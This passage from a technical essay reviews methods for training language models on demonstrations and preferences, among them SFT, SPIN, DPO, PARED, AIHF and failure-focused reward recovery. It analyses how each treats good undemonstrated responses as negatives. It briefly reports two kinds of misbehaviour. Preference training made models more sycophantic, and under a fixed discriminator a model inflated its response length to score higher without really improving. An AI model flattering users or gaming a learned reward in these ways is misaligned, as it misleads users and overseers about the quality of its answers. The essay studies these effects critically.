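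*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that combined methods discard too much of what demonstrations imply. Methods that only rank demonstrations against each other, or compare a demonstration only with slight variations of it, lose the information that demonstrations are better than most other trajectories. This is a much weaker claim than that demonstrations are better than all other trajectories. It almost certainly holds when the comparison is with all the movements a robot arm could make, but Xu and Denil's argument implies that it is less reliable when the comparison is with the attempts of an arm that has learned to succeed.

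## Evidence from training language models on demonstrations and preferences

We can describe a language model's task as an MDP in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. A response that an expert wrote for the prompt is a demonstration, and every other response is unlabelled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstrated response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. A shorter apology might be just as good, but the dataset contains only one response to this question.

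The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still too many good ones for any dataset to cover.

### How fine-tuning lowers the probability of unseen responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations. It adjusts the model to make the demonstrated responses more probable, by minimising

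loss = − average of log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the demonstrated response and π the model's probability. The formula contains no reward function and no negative examples. But the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so the model can only make the demonstration more probable by making other responses less probable. The partition function does the same in maximum-entropy IRL.

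Suppose that A, B, C and D are four responses to a prompt, each as good or bad as the corresponding route, and that the model has a separate score for each response. A training step on A lowers the score of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

| Response | Before | After one step on A |
|---|---|---|
| A (good, demonstrated) | 30% | 55% |
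| B (equally good) | 30% | 20% |
| C (mediocre) | 39% | 24% |
| D (dangerous) | 1% | 0.9% |

B loses a third of its probability and D only a tenth. The step takes the most probability from the responses that were already likely, whether or not they were good.

Real models don't have a separate score for each response. Raising the probability of one polite apology usually raises that of similar apologies, so B may gain along with A, as it did when the two routes shared a feature. Demonstrations from many writers can also help B. As Zeng and colleagues explain, SFT minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the experts' distribution to the model's, a measure of how far apart the two are. The best possible model therefore gives each response as often as the experts would. If half of the experts would write B, the model gives B a probability of one half. But a good response that experts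 rarely write still gets a low probability.

One can read a reward off the fine-tuned model by taking log π(y | x), and Zeng and colleagues do this when they test fine-tuned models as judges of other responses. It is the trivial estimator from the identifiability results, which fits any behaviour perfectly. They also set out an IRL version of the problem. It maximises the same likelihood, but requires the model to be optimal for some reward r, less a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

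π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Zeng and colleagues expect this to generalise better than SFT because the model learns a goal instead of only copying demonstrations. But requiring the model to be optimal for some reward r can't improve generalisation by itself if r may be any function. Setting r = β log(π/π_ref) makes any model optimal, as long as it only gives responses that the reference model could also produce. Any advantage must come from a more restricted reward or from the procedure that learns it, which trains on the model's own responses as well as the demonstrations.

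### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced a simple procedure of this kind, called SPIN. In each round, the current model π_t answers the prompts, and training then favours the demonstrated response y over the model's own response y′:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x)] )

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to preference pairs without training a separate reward model. In DPO, somebody has judged each pair. SPIN instead always counts the demonstration as the winner, as the Minecraft experiment with automatic labels did, so if the model writes B, B counts as the loser.

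The 2024 experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations that a commercial chat model generated. SPIN's first round used 50,000 of the model's own responses and performed about as well as DPO with 62,000 new preference pairs. After the second round, SPIN was ahead on most benchmarks. Treating the model's responses as worse than the demonstrations was therefore useful on average, which is plausible when most of the demonstrations are in fact better.

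Zeng and colleagues got a very different result from a second round of SPIN. They also started from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on UltraChat, and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored out of ten. SPIN raised the score from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, but the score fell to 3.29 after the second. Their IRL method, which trains a separate reward model and then optimises the language model against it with reinforcement learning, scored 6.33 after the first round and 6.60 after the second. It labels the pairs the same way as SPIN, so false negatives alone can't explain SPIN's drop.

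Part of the explanation may be that SPIN overshoots. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if winners and losers come from separate sources, the ideal score for a response is the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. Suppose experts write A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the model writes each half the time. With β at 0.1, a perfectly trained SPIN model would write A 98 per cent of the time after one round, and almost always B after the next. With β at 1, it would match the experts in one round. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so the swings should be smaller.

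*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces the instability to the structure of the loss. When the model's response is identical to the demonstration, the two terms of the loss cancel for any new model, so the pair has no effect on training. *SPACE* (2025) replaces the comparison with a classifier that scores each response separately as real or synthetic, and reports better results than SPIN and SFT with much less annotated data. This may well stabilise training, but the classifier still labels responses by their source, so a good response by the model belongs to the negative class.

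### A discriminator with eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present PARED, a form of GAIL whose discriminator receives only eight numbers about each response: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five proportions that describe the topic, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so a designer can inspect all 44 weights. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. As the model being trained changes, PARED refits the discriminator to that model's recent responses.

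For the main experiment, Wiliński and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, with stricter instructions for the children's half. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, starting either from the developer's instruction-tuned version or from that version after SFT on the demonstrations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's responses with those of the instruction-tuned version on 400 new prompts for each audience. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

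| Method | Qwen | Qwen, after SFT | Gemma | Gemma, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations as winners | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Maximise helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

For both models, PARED after SFT did better than SFT alone, so the demonstrations contained useful information that SFT had not extracted. Compared with the third method, which maximises the average of the two scores and ignores the demonstrations, PARED after SFT did better with Qwen but much worse with Gemma. PARED needs no new preference labels, but two of its eight features are already another model's quality scores, and for Gemma those scores were more useful by themselves. On a second dataset, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED raised Qwen to 71.7 per cent without prior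 SFT and 66.6 per cent with it, compared with 56.1 per cent for SFT alone.

### Whether fewer features mean fewer false negatives

In principle, restricting the features protects good responses that nobody demonstrated. Two responses with the same eight numbers get the same reward, however different their wording, so the discriminator can't score B below A if the two match in helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Wiliński and colleagues also prove that the best discriminator gives every response the same score once the model's responses match the demonstrations in the averages of the features, their squares and their products.

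The protection does not cover features on which good responses differ. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then kept it fixed. It had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. Based on the two terms that involve only length, an adult response of 200 tokens had 44 per cent lower odds of counting as a demonstration than one of 532 tokens, the average length of the demonstrations. The exact figure also depends on terms that multiply length by other features. With this discriminator, a concise and correct response would be a false negative because it was short.

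The same weights produced false positives. As Qwen trained on the fixed reward after SFT, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Its responses scored above the demonstrations more than 90 per cent of the time, but its win rate was only 58.1 per cent. Refitting the discriminator kept the average near 650 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8 per cent. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7 per cent for a fixed discriminator and 84.6 per cent for a refitted one. The choice of features mattered here, as it did for the routes.

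Two further tests suggest that the discriminator partly learned which model wrote a response. It ranked a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random response from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both, using the special instructions for the demonstrations and neutral instructions for the other responses, a discriminator ranked the demonstration higher 67.6 per cent of the time. Some of the drop must reflect real differences in quality between the two models. But a neutral GPT-5.1 response to an ordinary adult question is often good, and a discriminator that ranks it lower would be penalising it only because it wasn't a demonstration.

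In the second test, the discriminator chose the best of 16 responses that were all written by GPT-OSS-20B, so it could not use authorship to tell them apart. Its choice beat a random alternative 58.2 per cent of the time overall, and for adults the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Wiliński and colleagues plausibly attribute the modest gain to the similarity of the 16 responses. A modest gain would also be expected if much of the discriminator's skill lay in recognising GPT-5.1.

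None of these experiments measures false negatives directly. That would require finding model responses that are as good as the demonstrations and checking whether the discriminator scores them lower. PARED labels every response from the current model as negative and, unlike PU learning, does not estimate how many are good.

### One model of choice for both kinds of data

Zeng and colleagues derive the loss functions for demonstrations and preferences from the same formula. A person who chooses among responses has some default habits, given by π_ref, and departs from them when the reward is worth it. This gives the formula for π\* above. A demonstration is again a choice among all possible responses, and a preference a choice between two, for which the formula predicts

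P(y preferred to y′) = π\*(y | x) / (π\*(y | x) + π\*(y′ | x))

If the default habits favour neither response, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The default can represent a driver's habit, which earlier models of the driver could not. If the driver's default is to take A 97 per cent of the time, he has a 74 per cent chance of taking A ten times in a row even when all four routes are equally good, so the trips are hardly evidence against B. The default makes less sense for judges. If π_ref gives A 30 per cent and B 10 per cent, and both are equally good, the formula predicts that a judge who reads them side by side will choose A three times out of four. In practice, π_ref is the language model before training, and its default probabilities may differ from the habits of the people who wrote the demonstrations.

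Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes "complete information on the menu of available choices". This choice-set assumption is far from true for text, because a writer considers only a handful of responses, while the formula counts every other possible response as rejected. The algorithm can't sum over all possible responses, so it samples some from the current model and treats those as rejected. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the expert data are high-quality. High-quality demonstrations are necessary but not sufficient, because the model's own responses may be equally good.

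They then argue that developers usually learn rewards from preferences alone for practical reasons, and that nothing in the theory requires it. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first run SFT on demonstrations, then train the reward model on preference pairs. SFT doesn't require the model to be optimal for some reward, which avoids a difficult problem with one optimisation nested inside another. Learning a reward from demonstrations also takes more memory, and the model has to generate new responses throughout training. This explains the practice well, but IRL also has to invent the losing responses, whereas preference data include real ones.

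Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) is the joint method that follows from this view. It trains one reward model on

γ × (log-likelihood of demonstrations) + α × (log-likelihood of preferences)

and alternates between updating the reward and updating the language model. With γ at zero, it reduces to ordinary reward learning from preferences.

Zeng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The AIHF reward model ranked 72.6 per cent of pairs correctly on average, compared with 71.2 per cent for a model trained on preferences alone. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent, while on difficult chat questions it fell from 56.6 to 55.4 per cent. AIHF also had more data, since it was trained on demonstrations as well as the same preferences.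 These results show that demonstrations can improve a reward model, at least for reasoning. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model underrates good alternatives, because none of its pairs has two equally good responses.

Even with preference pairs, training has to account for responses that nobody has judged. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which the reference model writes the first two equally often and never the third. In the only preference pair, the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is then equally low whether the trained model always writes the first response or sometimes writes the third, which nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't have this problem, because the penalty rules out responses that the reference model never writes.

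### Recovering a reward that is already known

In most language-model experiments, nobody knows the true reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) used a known reward, a public toxicity classifier, to train small language models of 135 to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. The researchers then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of responses per model family. Each pair had one response from the original model and one from the detoxified model. The detoxified model's response was always labelled the winner, so these labels too record where a response came from.

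The learned reward is a function of features h of the response, and each pair restricts it only by requiring

θ · (h(winner) − h(loser)) ≥ 0

Many values of the weights θ satisfy all 20,000 conditions, the same ambiguity Ng and Russell found for demonstrations. Patel and colleagues propose focusing on "failures", the pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and requiring a larger margin on them. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit.

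A smaller set isn't necessarily better, because it may exclude the true reward. Suppose the detoxified model writes A and the original model writes an equally good B. Their scores are equal under the true reward, so the pair counts as a failure and the stricter margin excludes that reward. Maximum-margin planning could exclude the true reward in the same way.

The results support this. The table gives two measures for the 410-million-parameter model. The first is how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, where 1 is perfect. The second is the distance between the learned and true rewards after adjusting for scale and level, where lower is better.

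| Method | Separation (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from small score gaps | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from small score gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

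When true toxicity labels identified the failures, the learned reward moved closer to the true one. When the method identified failures without those labels, the learned reward separated the classes better but ended up further from the true reward than those learned by the ordinary methods. (Patel and colleagues write that the self-supervised version came closest, but their table contradicts this.) The labels seem to account for much of the improvement.

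The recovered reward was still useful for reducing toxicity, even though the true reward had not been identified. Retraining an original model on the recovered reward reduced the share of toxic responses to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also varied the content of the pairs while keeping their number fixed. When most of the losing responses were toxic, all the methods recovered the reward fairly well. When most pairs consisted of two non-toxic responses, every method did worse, and the method that concentrates on failures could do slightly worse than the others. This is the closest of these experiments to a test of false negatives, because the true reward does not count the losing responses in such pairs as bad. But these pairs also contain less information about toxicity, so mislabelling may not explain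 the whole decline.

### The case for learning from what people reject

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should collect mainly labels on bad behaviour. The position paper reports no new experiments but cites results from several methods. Negative Sample Reinforcement penalises wrong answers to mathematics problems without rewarding right ones, and it matched standard reinforcement learning on two benchmarks. Distributional Dispreference Optimization learns only from responses that people rejected. A method for making models forget unwanted material matched the safety of RLHF with 2 per cent of the computation. Cheng also cites evidence that annotators sometimes prefer flattering responses to correct ones, so that training on preferences makes models more sycophantic.

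Cheng draws a much more general conclusion from these results, arguing that no finite set of preferences can specify what makes one response better than another, because that depends on the reader, the purpose and many interacting qualities. Cheng considers errors, however, to be discrete and finite, and people can check them one at a time. Each prohibition removes some responses and never restores any, so with enough prohibitions whatever remains should be roughly acceptable. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it.

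The cited results don't support so general a claim, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of positive data. Cheng explains the success of negative-only training by saying that probability moves from the wrong answers to others that were already likely under the pre-trained model. Those answers are likely because the model was pre-trained on text that people wrote, which is a form of learning from positive examples. The experiments show that negative feedback can be enough to improve a model that already produces many good answers, but not that it contains more information than positive feedback for a learner without that knowledge.

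In the four-route example, forbidding D leaves the planner with A, B and C, for an average reward of 0.67, while a single demonstration of A is enough to get 1. If A is closed, the demonstration doesn't help, but forbidding D still rules out the worst road. Prohibitions help a lot here because there are only four routes. With 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses, ruling them out one by one would achieve almost nothing, so the learner has to generalise from each rejected response to similar ones, which again depends on features. The usual prohibitions also permit an empty response.

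Many errors also depend on context. Wiliński and colleagues needed separate demonstrations for adults and children because an answer that is acceptable for one may be unacceptable for the other. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, and suggests using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and preferences for the rest. This narrower proposal seems sensible, and it doesn't require the claim that negative information is superior in general. KTO, one of the methods Cheng cites, already trains on responses labelled desirable as well as undesirable.

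### Judges and starting models

Wiliński and colleagues used a single language model as judge, and they warn that it may favour certain styles or lengths. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie when its choice changed. Ties made up 29 per cent of the comparisons for Gemma after SFT and PARED, and 57 per cent for Gemma trained directly on the two scores. The win rates exclude ties, but a false negative would show up in pairs of equally good responses, many of which are probably among the ties.

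Patel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a known reward, but theirs comes from a classifier that measures only toxicity, so a polite but useless response would still receive a high reward. Their results therefore don't show how well any method would recover a broader idea of a good response.

The starting model may matter more than the method. After SFT on the same 4,000 demonstrations, Qwen had a win rate of 79 per cent and Gemma 50 per cent, a larger gap than that between SFT and PARED for either model. The instruction-tuned models already produced many acceptable responses because their developers had trained them before the experiments. SPIN and the IRL method of Zeng and colleagues also started from models already trained on the demonstrations. A KL penalty then keeps such a model close to its starting behaviour, which may preserve good responses that the learned reward scores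 too low. To isolate the effect of treating good responses as negatives, an experimenter would have to start from one model and vary only the share of good responses among the supposed negatives.
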